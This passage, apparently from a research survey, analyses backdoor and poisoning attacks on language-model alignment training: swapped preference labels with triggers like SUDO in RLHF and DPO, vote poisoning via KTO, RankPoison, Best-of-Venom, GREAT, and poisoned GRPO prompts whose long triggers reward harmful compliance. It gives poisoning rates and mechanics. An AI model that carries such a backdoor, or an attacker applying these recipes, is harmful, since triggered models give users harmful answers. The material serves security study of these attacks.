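| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

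At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 212 pairs, both reward models already scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time, but the reversal was weak. Reversing every ranking of a reward model that is right 73% of the time would lower its accuracy to 27%, and the 7B model came close to this only at poisoning rates of 5% and above. On pairs without the trigger, the 7B model's accuracy stayed between 74% and 75% at every poisoning rate, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

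The choice of trigger hardly mattered. Rando and Tramèr tried six other strings, one of them a single character, and all worked about as well as SUDO. Carefully choosing which pairs to poison brought no consistent benefit. Poisoning only the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness worked better than random poisoning at a 3% poisoning rate (29.0% accuracy against 38.2%) but worse at 0.5% (49.1% against 42.5%).

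### Why the language model needs more poison

Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO with the poisoned 7B reward models and tested the resulting language models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, which is ten times as many as it took to mislead the reward model. The backdoor was stronger at 10%.

In one test, the 13B model with 5% poisoning was asked whether it would be best to run over a person who refuses to move from in front of a car. It answered yes when the prompt included the trigger, but otherwise replied by asking what the question was.

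The second stage is harder because the attacker neither writes nor labels the answers that PPO trains on. The language model has to produce harmful answers of its own, and the reward model has to score them clearly higher than harmless ones. A formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, which Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) use in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, shows how the two requirements combine. The policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

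$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, that the SFT model gives harmful answers to 1% of triggered prompts, and that all harmful answers get the same score and all harmless ones the same lower score. If the gap between the two scores is 0.1, the odds of a harmful answer rise by a factor of $e^1$, and the ideal policy gives one 2.7% of the time. With a gap of 0.5 the share is 60%, and with a gap of 1 it is 99.6%. The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs is the same in all three cases, since the harmful answer always scores higher. So a reward model can rank answers the wrong way round and still have little effect on the language model.

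More poison helps the attacker in two ways. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model became more confident in its reversed rankings as the poisoning rate rose. A higher rate also puts the trigger into more of the prompts that PPO uses. At 0.5% only one prompt in 200 contains it, and the language model has few chances to come up with a harmful answer and earn the reward. (A second pass of PPO over the prompts made 3% enough, though with a weaker backdoor.)

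Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may resist deliberately contradictory labels because it already has to tolerate many accidental ones, as annotators often disagree about which answer is more harmless. They did not test this idea, and it would not explain why the reward model was so easy to mislead.

A gap between ranking answers and writing them also appears without PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt touched on it. The models learned the poisoned preference, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. DPO still seems to be the easier target overall. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in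 *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned DPO with 0.5% of the same Anthropic data by choosing the most influential pairs.

### How good the backdoor was

Without the trigger, the average harmlessness of the answers did not fall as the poisoning rate rose. But clean performance also depends on whether the answers are useful. In sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, both models with 10% poisoning replied to untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but useless. The models trained without poison were not much better, and answered several of the sample prompts with "Sorry, what?"

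Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their RLHF training was brittle and sometimes produced badly formatted or useless text. They adjusted the KL penalty and gave the reward model degenerate text as rejected answers, but this did not fully solve the problem. They argue that it doesn't affect the main result, which is reasonable for the attack itself because the policies did maximize the poisoned reward. The argument is less convincing for stealth, since a developer would not release a model that answers with an ellipsis. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a useful assistant could carry the same backdoor.

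Model size made no clear difference, as both the 7B and the 13B model became vulnerable at 5%. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data and likewise found that larger models are not always more resistant.

The same laboratory later needed models whose backdoors were certain to work for a competition, so Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned 25% of the data for each of the five models. The 5% figure is better understood as the rate at which the backdoor starts to appear than as the rate an attacker would want.

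### Supervised training and narrow topics

Rando and Tramèr tested whether the backdoor generalized because of PPO or whether any training on the poisoned data would have had the same effect. They trained LLaMA-2 7B with supervised fine-tuning alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poison, where the PPO attack had worked. The trigger did not make these models generally harmful on new prompts and topics. They concluded that RLHF is harder to poison than supervised training, but that a backdoor planted through RLHF generalizes further.

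The first half of this conclusion has held up better than the second. In 2026, Sanderson and colleagues planted a general jailbreak trigger through supervised fine-tuning alone. They replaced the refusals with harmful answers in just 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%). The trigger then succeeded on more than 90% of held-out harmful questions, and the model almost never complied without it. The test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, so this was an easier test than one on new topics. Still, it shows that supervised training can produce a broad backdoor.

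The difference probably lies in the data. Sanderson and colleagues used poisoned examples in which the model plainly agrees to a harmful request. In the Anthropic data, the answer the annotator rejected is often only slightly worse than the other one. For example, in response to a question about ambushing a politician, the assistant claims ignorance in one answer and says the question is serious in the other. Imitating such answers teaches a model little about compliance. A reward model may still learn a general preference from thousands of them, and PPO can then push the policy much further in that direction than any single example goes.

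An attacker with a narrower aim needs less poisoned data. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder, the attack succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate. The trigger worked well on prompts about murder but had a limited effect on other harmful topics. Against the reward model, the narrow attack was weaker than random poisoning at a 0.5% rate, leaving accuracy at 54.4% compared with 42.5%. Its advantage appeared in the PPO stage, perhaps because similar prompts repeatedly reinforce the same kind of answer.

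### The starting model and the 5% figure

The experiment used Anthropic's existing dataset, whose answers came from Anthropic's models rather than LLaMA-2, and the attacker could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack. Rando and Tramèr note that the attack might behave differently in a full RLHF run that collects new comparisons during training. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels. Developers find such checks difficult, and checking becomes harder if they train on feedback from millions of chat users.

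*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack through user feedback, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can write prompts that sometimes lead it to produce an unwanted statement, then vote for that statement when it appears. A few hundred such interactions were enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model false facts or insecure coding habits. However, the attack has no trigger, and the training used the votes directly, without a reward model or PPO, so the study leaves the harder stage of Rando and Tramèr's attack untested.

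In their 2023 experiment, Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, so their language models had already seen the trigger together with harmful answers before PPO began. They say in a footnote, without giving figures, that the attack also works when the supervised data is clean.

Sanderson and colleagues tested the two stages separately on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, with the same Anthropic data for the reward model and for PPO. When the supervised data was clean, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data produced an attack success rate near zero. When both stages were poisoned with the same trigger, the attack succeeded against the larger models. In Llama-3 8B with a poisoned reward model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples was enough to make triggered answers visibly more harmful. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the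 combined attack even when 10% of the reward model's data was poisoned.

The starting model is the most likely reason for the disagreement with the footnote. Sanderson and colleagues began with thousands of refusal examples, so their models seldom complied with a harmful request before PPO. In the worked example above, if the SFT model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 triggered prompts instead of once in 100, a score gap of 0.5 raises the share of harmful answers to only 1.5%, not 60%. The policy may never produce a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. A few poisoned examples in the supervised data avoid this problem by making such answers common whenever the trigger appears.

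The combination requires attackers to coordinate on a trigger. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, as two independent attackers would, neither had much effect on Llama-3 8B after PPO. An annotator who supplies only preference labels is therefore less able to plant a backdoor than the 2023 results suggested if the developer guards its supervised dataset well.

### Promoting a name: Best-of-Venom

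An attacker may want something less conspicuous than harmful answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group in a positive or negative light. Their attack has no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but it goes through the same two stages and shows what each requires.

The attacker publishes a preference dataset and adds new pairs to it instead of swapping labels. In most of these pairs, the preferred answer praises or criticizes a name the attacker chose. The other pairs train the reward model to reject mentions with the wrong sentiment. A language model wrote the added answers to resemble the originals, which makes them hard to spot. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 pairs to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). They also added favorable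 examples to the supervised data.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the selected answers. They repeated this three times with an 11-billion-parameter model. They expect PPO to be vulnerable too but did not test it.

The poisoned reward models scored the planted kind of answer above the originally preferred one in 80% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and sentiment, with no loss of accuracy on clean pairs. An attack on the language model counted as successful if mentions of the target name increased from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. Of 24 attacks (six names, two sentiments, two datasets), 18 succeeded. Negative mentions were harder to plant than positive ones. In ten of the twelve positive attacks,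 at least 95% of answers eventually mentioned the name favorably, even when it was irrelevant to the question. This counted as success, but any developer would notice it, and attackers usually use a trigger to avoid such exposure.

The attack always worked when the supervised model already mentioned the name with the right sentiment in more than 5.3% of its answers. Sanderson and colleagues later found the same dependence on the starting policy with PPO. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, it seldom picked one with the planted name unless most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend that developers take the data for supervised training and for the reward model from different sources.

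### Swapping labels only: RankPoison

Pathmanathan and colleagues consider universal backdoors less practical because they doubt that an annotator could add a trigger to prompts. This objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's procedure, in which annotators wrote the prompts, but it does apply wherever a company supplies the prompts and answers and annotators only choose between the answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, designed an attack for that situation called RankPoison, in which the attacker changes no text and only decides which labels to swap.

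The goal is to make the model's answers longer. Providers charge by the token, so longer answers cost money, and the change doesn't conflict with safety training. RankPoison selects the labels in three steps:

1. It keeps the pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one, so that swapping the labels rewards length.
2. Among these, it keeps the pairs whose two answers a clean reward model scores almost equally. Swapping them does little damage to the safety training.
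3. From the remainder, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in length.

Wang and colleagues used RankPoison to swap 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. When the same number of labels were swapped at random, among pairs with a shorter preferred answer, the model gave a longer answer on 57.1% of prompts. Random swapping also damaged safety more, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. Without its second step, RankPoison produced even longer answers, averaging 116 tokens, but 16.7% of answers were harmful.

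To turn this into a backdoor, Wang and colleagues swapped labels only on questions that begin with "How", a trigger that already occurs in the data. The backdoor was not very selective. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's on 70.2% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 54.4% of prompts without it. Average length rose by 16 tokens with the trigger and by 9 without. Clean performance also suffered, as harmful answers to untriggered prompts increased from 8.5% to 14.3%. The reward model had learned the condition much more precisely. Its tendency to favor longer answers doubled on "How" questions and barely changed on others, but much of that precision was lost in PPO.

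RankPoison assumes an attacker who can see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, which a single annotator can't do. The attack also uses a clean reward model, but that requirement is easier to meet because an ordinary harmfulness classifier worked almost as well.

Kusaka and colleagues later proved that attacks of this kind can often achieve the same result with fewer swaps. They study a reward model that computes its score from a fixed set of features of the prompt and answer. When the developer fits such a model, the labels affect the result only through one weighted sum per feature, where each pair is weighted by how much its two answers differ in that feature. With a single feature, swapping one pair whose answers differ by 4 has the same effect as swapping four pairs whose answers differ by 1. An attacker can therefore take the labels that any existing attack would swap and compute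 a smaller set that yields the same reward model. The reduction is greatest when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features.

The proof assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously, whereas a real label is either swapped or not. Kusaka and colleagues also report experiments in which their method misled the reward model with far fewer swapped labels. It does not help with the harder step of transferring the backdoor from the reward model to the language model.

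### A class of prompts as the trigger: GREAT

A word such as SUDO is easy to find in a dataset, and users are unlikely to type it by accident. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses as its trigger any request for help with violence from a user who sounds angry. The model is meant to give harmful answers when both features are present and refuse otherwise. People other than the attacker can set off this backdoor without knowing it exists. Dutta and colleagues are concerned that angry people with violent intentions could receive actionable advice this way.

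Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write more than 5,000 angry remarks and selected a varied, representative set. They added these to violent prompts in the Anthropic data and swapped the labels. Most of their experiments used DPO. In those, angry remarks on subjects that the training data did not cover also triggered the backdoor, so the models had learned more than a list of phrases.

They also ran the attack with PPO on two small models. The table shows how often violent requests with new angry remarks received harmful answers, compared with models poisoned with the word SUDO.

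| Model and poisoning rate | GREAT, new angry remarks | SUDO, new angry remarks | SUDO, its own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 57.3% | 42.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 69.2% | 46.3% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 65.5% | 43.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 75.4% | 49.4% | 70.3% |

A class of prompts can serve as a trigger almost as reliably as a fixed word. But these models were not very safe even on normal prompts, where they gave harmful answers 22% to 25% of the time. Even the models that had learned only SUDO complied with more than 40% of angry violent requests. The comparison includes no model trained without poison, so it is unclear how much of GREAT's success rate comes from the backdoor and how much from the requests themselves.

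The last column also shows that the 5% threshold of 2023 is not a general minimum for PPO. With only 1% poison, SUDO raised the rate of harmful answers to over 60%. Several differences favored the attacker. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts, much like the narrow attack that Rando and Tramèr carried out at 3%, and they also poisoned the supervised data. They tuned the training settings in trial runs with the SUDO trigger, whereas an annotator has to accept the developer's settings. The poison rate an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the breadth of the target, the supervised data and the training settings.

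## Preference poisoning without a separate reward model

An annotator who attacks RLHF by swapping labels has to mislead a reward model and then rely on PPO to pass the error on to the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to RLHF.

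### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, in which the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. They rearranged it to give the reward for which a policy would be ideal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this reward into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$:

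$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the SFT model. The answer's score $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of this fraction, so the language model acts as its own reward model. When $\beta$ is small, the model has to move far from the SFT model to change the scores much.

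At the start of training, the fraction is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the scores become 0.23 and −0.23, and the loss falls to 0.49. If an attacker had swapped the labels on this pair, the same model would have a loss of 0.95.

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, as in supervised training. The model writes no answers during training and receives no reward, so DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, and Rafailov and colleagues call it "RL-free". It still belongs with RLHF because it solves the same KL-penalized objective using the same kind of labels, although this equivalence applies to the ideal solution and may not hold for a model trained on a limited number of pairs.

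### What a swapped label does

In the attack by Rando and Tramèr, PPO could reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model wrote one itself. In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the dataset, and a swapped label raises its score even if the model would never have written it. DPO also removes a stage that could have weakened the poison. The language model trains directly on the poisoned prompts, so the attacker doesn't need the developer to reuse the annotators' prompts later.

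The strength of each push depends on how wrong the model currently is about the pair. DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the model's own score. In the example above, the second factor is 0.39 with the honest label. With the swapped label it is 0.61, in the opposite direction. The two always add up to 1, so swapping a label changes the total push by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far.

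In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show that for log-linear policies, which compute probabilities from a fixed set of features, each swapped label shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector. An attacker who wants a particular policy can calculate the total shift needed and look for labels whose vectors add up to it. Finding the smallest such set of labels is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no such set exists. In a neural network, the shift also depends on the model's current parameters, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

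Yang and colleagues found a similar rule for reward models with linear scores. A swapped label has much the same effect in DPO as in reward-model training, but in DPO it changes the model that people will use. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that preference data also contains accidental errors and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of swaps, including deliberate ones.

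### Random and selected pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much poisoned data is needed to backdoor a model trained with DPO, using the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr. They added a trigger to the end of some prompts, swapped the preference labels, and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They chose the pairs to poison either at random or by taking those where a DPO model trained on clean data scored the chosen answer furthest above the rejected one. Swapping the labels on those pairs contradicted the honest data as strongly as possible.

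The table shows how much more harmful the answers became when the trigger was present, as scored by a clean reward model. The figures are averages over 200 test prompts after five passes through the training data.

| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
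| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs had a clear effect when the pairs were selected, but almost none when they were chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that 0.5% of selected pairs can do roughly what 4% to 5% of random pairs do. The evidence is strongest for Llama 2. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to prompts containing the trigger from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the average was 3.42 with 0.5% selected pairs and 3.43 with 4% random pairs. For Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% of selected pairs was about half as effective as 4% of random ones. The effect also depended on the number of training passes. After two passes, Llama 2 scored 2.09 with 0.5% selected pairs, barely above the 1.99 with random pairs.

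Selecting pairs to poison requires much more access than an annotator has. The attacker must see the whole dataset, be able to swap any label in it, and train a clean copy of the model under attack. A different model is a poor substitute, since Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The trigger also made the attack much easier. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to swap about 25% of the labels, even with selected pairs, to make Mistral harmful on all prompts without a trigger.

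Pathmanathan and colleagues present DPO as more vulnerable than PPO, for which they cite Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 4% to 5%. In their appendix, however, the two methods produced similarly harmful answers when trained on data with 10% random poison. DPO made two passes over the data, to match one for the reward model and one for PPO. They also place the threshold for both methods at around 4% to 5% when the poisoning is random. The difference they found therefore concerns poisoning of selected pairs. Rando and Tramèr had found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs for PPO, but they used a different selection method, and Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test theirs against PPO.

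Newer results do show a difference between DPO and PPO when the poisoned examples are chosen at random. Sanderson and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on clean supervised data and then swapped randomly chosen preference labels. The attack success rate reached 100% with DPO at a poisoning rate of 2%, while even 5% was not enough with a reward model and PPO, as noted earlier.

The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Sanderson and colleagues used models that had learned to refuse, so PPO had few harmful answers to reinforce, whereas DPO could learn from the harmful answers in the dataset. If the starting model already gives harmful answers fairly often, PPO has more of them to reinforce and this advantage of DPO shrinks.

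Poisoning the supervised data also helps an attack on DPO, but the attack can work without it. In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs produced a strong backdoor sooner than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The combined attack used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 compared with 640, because the set of refusals is much smaller than the set of preference pairs.

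### Preferring an answer and writing it

With DPO, the model does not need to discover the attacker's answer, but it may still not learn to write such answers. The clearest evidence is an experiment with 10% poisoned pairs about AI, reported in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026). In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. The table compares the models before and after one pass of DPO.

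| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model favors the attacker's answer | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that receive a negative answer | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the preference almost perfectly but often did not act on it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this gap because it measures preferences on training pairs and behavior on new prompts, so some of the difference could come from poor generalization. The experiment also had only one training run per model.

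Still, a gap of this kind is to be expected, because the loss depends only on how the scores of two given answers compare, while a model that is writing chooses among all possible answers. Suppose that a model initially writes a negative answer 1% of the time, a particular neutral answer 9% of the time, and other neutral answers 90% of the time. Training on a pair in which the negative answer is preferred and the particular neutral answer is rejected might change these shares to 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. The model now favors the negative answer over the rejected one by 20 to 1, but it still writes something neutral 98% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more extreme counterexample, in which a model ranks two answers correctly but mostly writes a third that is much worse than either.

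DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, because the loss falls as long as the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one, relative to the SFT model. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" for a single prompt. On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. Their analysis shows that displacement is stronger when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that it also occurs on test data.

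The two answers in each poisoned pair about AI contained similar information, so displacement may have weakened that attack. We can't tell from the appendix, because it reports which answer had the higher probability but not whether either probability rose.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, also had trouble when the preferred and rejected answers were alike. They gave the attacker full control over the training of Llama-2-7B-Chat and used topics such as OpenAI and Joe Biden as triggers. DPO failed to make the model more positive about these topics, probably because the rejected answers were the model's original ones, which were already positive. Negative bias was easier to plant. On a scale from 0 to 1, DPO raised average negativity from 0.13 to 0.29, compared with 0.21 for supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. But the results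 were erratic. For Biden, negativity was 0.61 with 5% poisoned data and only 0.32 with 50%.

Displacement may help an attacker who wants harmful answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO on unpoisoned data to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability shifted from refusals to answers that complied. Compliance is the main alternative to a refusal, whereas a neutral answer about AI has many neutral alternatives. This could be one reason why swapped harmlessness labels worked much better than the pairs about AI in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues.

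### Votes from ordinary users

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who is an ordinary user and can only submit prompts and vote on answers. Here too, the votes train the language model without a separate reward model. The experiments mostly used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons. KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, relative to the starting model.

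The attacker's prompts must produce the unwanted answer sometimes but not always, because a vote can change little once the answer always appears. In tests, such prompts produced it in 68% of samples from Zephyr-7B and 47% of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, both open models.

Hillel and colleagues then simulated the feedback and trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. One set of votes promoted the claim that an imaginary animal exists. Before training, the model chose this false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterward, it chose it in 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

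The attack was much less effective at planting false facts and news when the model was tested with open-ended questions. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it wrote false statements 16% of the time. The main obstacle seems to be getting the false claims to carry over from the attacker's contrived prompts to ordinary questions. When Hillel and colleagues put false claims directly into the training data as answers to ordinary questions, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers.

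Insecure code was easier to plant. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier for votes to strengthen an ability the model already has than to replace a fact.

When the attack on facts about the imaginary animal used DPO instead of KTO, it raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim by only 11% and affected 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to those of KTO, but the effect on the multiple-choice test is far smaller with DPO.

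These results meet only some of the conditions for a backdoor. The attacker chose the behavior, training caused it, and the model's general ability survived, although the study did not test its safety more widely. But the false answer about the imaginary animal has no trigger. Anyone who asks about the animal may get it, which makes this targeted poisoning. The insecure code comes closer to a backdoor because the poisoned examples concerned requests to one website. If the model wrote unsafe code only for that site, the site's name would work as a trigger, but the reported results do not show that its other code stayed safe.

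A user who writes prompts could also put a trigger word in some of them and vote differently when it is present. Hillel and colleagues did not test this. The model would still have to produce the unwanted answer before the attacker could vote for it, which partly restores the protection that DPO removes when an attacker supplies complete preference pairs.

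## Poisoned training prompts with automatically checked answers

Annotators and users can attack preference training because their judgments determine what the model learns to prefer. When a program checks the answers instead, training no longer uses these judgments, and one might expect backdoor poisoning to become impossible. Sanderson and colleagues argue this for GRPO when one trusted party runs the training. Their argument has three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

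1. The policy writes the completions that it trains on.
2. A fixed rule scores these completions, so no preference labels come in from outside.
3. An outsider can corrupt training only by supplying completions or preference labels.

The first two premises hold for ordinary training with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they are enough to rule out swapped labels. The third is false because RLVR requires prompts and reference answers, which developers often take from other people. An outsider can therefore have something to poison. Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that GRPO has "no injection surface" for someone who wants to corrupt alignment training depends on the third premise, so it does not follow.

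### Where the prompts come from

In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million training examples from public RLVR datasets to their origins. Over 99.7% of the examples came from 20 original sources, such as websites and competitions. Most of the datasets are filtered, rewritten or recombined versions of earlier ones, and many do not document where their examples came from.

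Changes to the examples in one dataset can spread to many others. The creators of Eurus-2-RL-Data turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and many later datasets inherited the altered questions. Unwanted material spreads too. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 training examples that overlapped with math benchmark questions, which developers normally try to keep out of training. Many differed only in formatting, which makes them hard for simple filters to catch.

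Model developers use these collections. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning, each with about 260,000 prompts from public RLVR releases and a small set of the developers' own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a set of 13,300 math prompts that the developers filtered from four public datasets.

None of this is evidence that anyone has poisoned such a dataset, and an attacker's prompts would have to get past the developers' filtering. But a quick look at the data might miss them. If 2% of the prompts were malicious, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time.

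### How an accurate check can reward harm

Guo and colleagues study an attacker who publishes training prompts with correct reference answers and does not alter the program that checks the model's answers. Each poisoned prompt contains a trigger, a problem with a checkable answer and a harmful request. The trigger is a long instruction that links the two tasks, so a model that refuses the harmful request also leaves the problem unsolved. A refusal earns a reward of 0, while a completion that complies and solves the problem earns 1.

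Suppose the model writes eight completions of a poisoned prompt, the number Guo and colleagues used. One complies and solves the problem, and the other seven refuse. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the compliant completion gets an advantage of 2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. Training then makes the whole compliant completion more likely, including the harmful part, although the program checked only the answer to the problem. This works only if the model already complies occasionally, since eight refusals would give no signal.

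The checking program does not test for harm, so a completion that solved the problem and ignored the harmful request would also earn a reward of 1. If the model often responded this way, training would reinforce harmless behavior. The instruction has to make such responses rare, which helps explain why the trigger is so long.

A theoretical result shows what the poisoned prompts change. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, showed that the formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF carries over to verifiable rewards. Each kind of completion gains a factor of $w = e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the chance that a completion of that kind is correct. If $s$ is the chance that it is safe, the overall share of safe completions changes by at most

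$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the mean are those under the starting model. If safety and correctness are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves the share of safe completions unchanged. This is plausible for ordinary math problems, and Cho and colleagues found that RLVR on math and coding tasks preserved the safety of Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts.

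Poisoned prompts break this independence. Suppose that $\beta = 0.25$, that 5% of the completions of a poisoned prompt comply and half of these solve the problem, and that the rest refuse and solve nothing. The ideal policy weights compliant completions by a factor of $e^{2} = 7.4$ and refusals by a factor of 1, so it complies 28% of the time. If half the refusals had also contained a correct solution, both factors would be 7.4 and the share of compliant completions would remain at 5%.

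Cho and colleagues also proved a limit for cases without independence. This limit depends on how far the policy moves from the starting model. In this example it is about 1.06, which gives no protection because a share can never change by more than 1.

### Results in five models

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They added 200 poisoned prompts to 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding problems, so the poisoned prompts made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the training data. They then trained each model with GRPO for five passes over the data and tested it on harmful requests from three public test sets.

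The table shows attack success rates. An attack counted as successful if at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful, so these rates are higher than they would be for single answers. For example, if each answer had a 10% chance of being harmful, the model would score 57%.

| Model | Original | Clean math | Math with poison | Science with poison | Code with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
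| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

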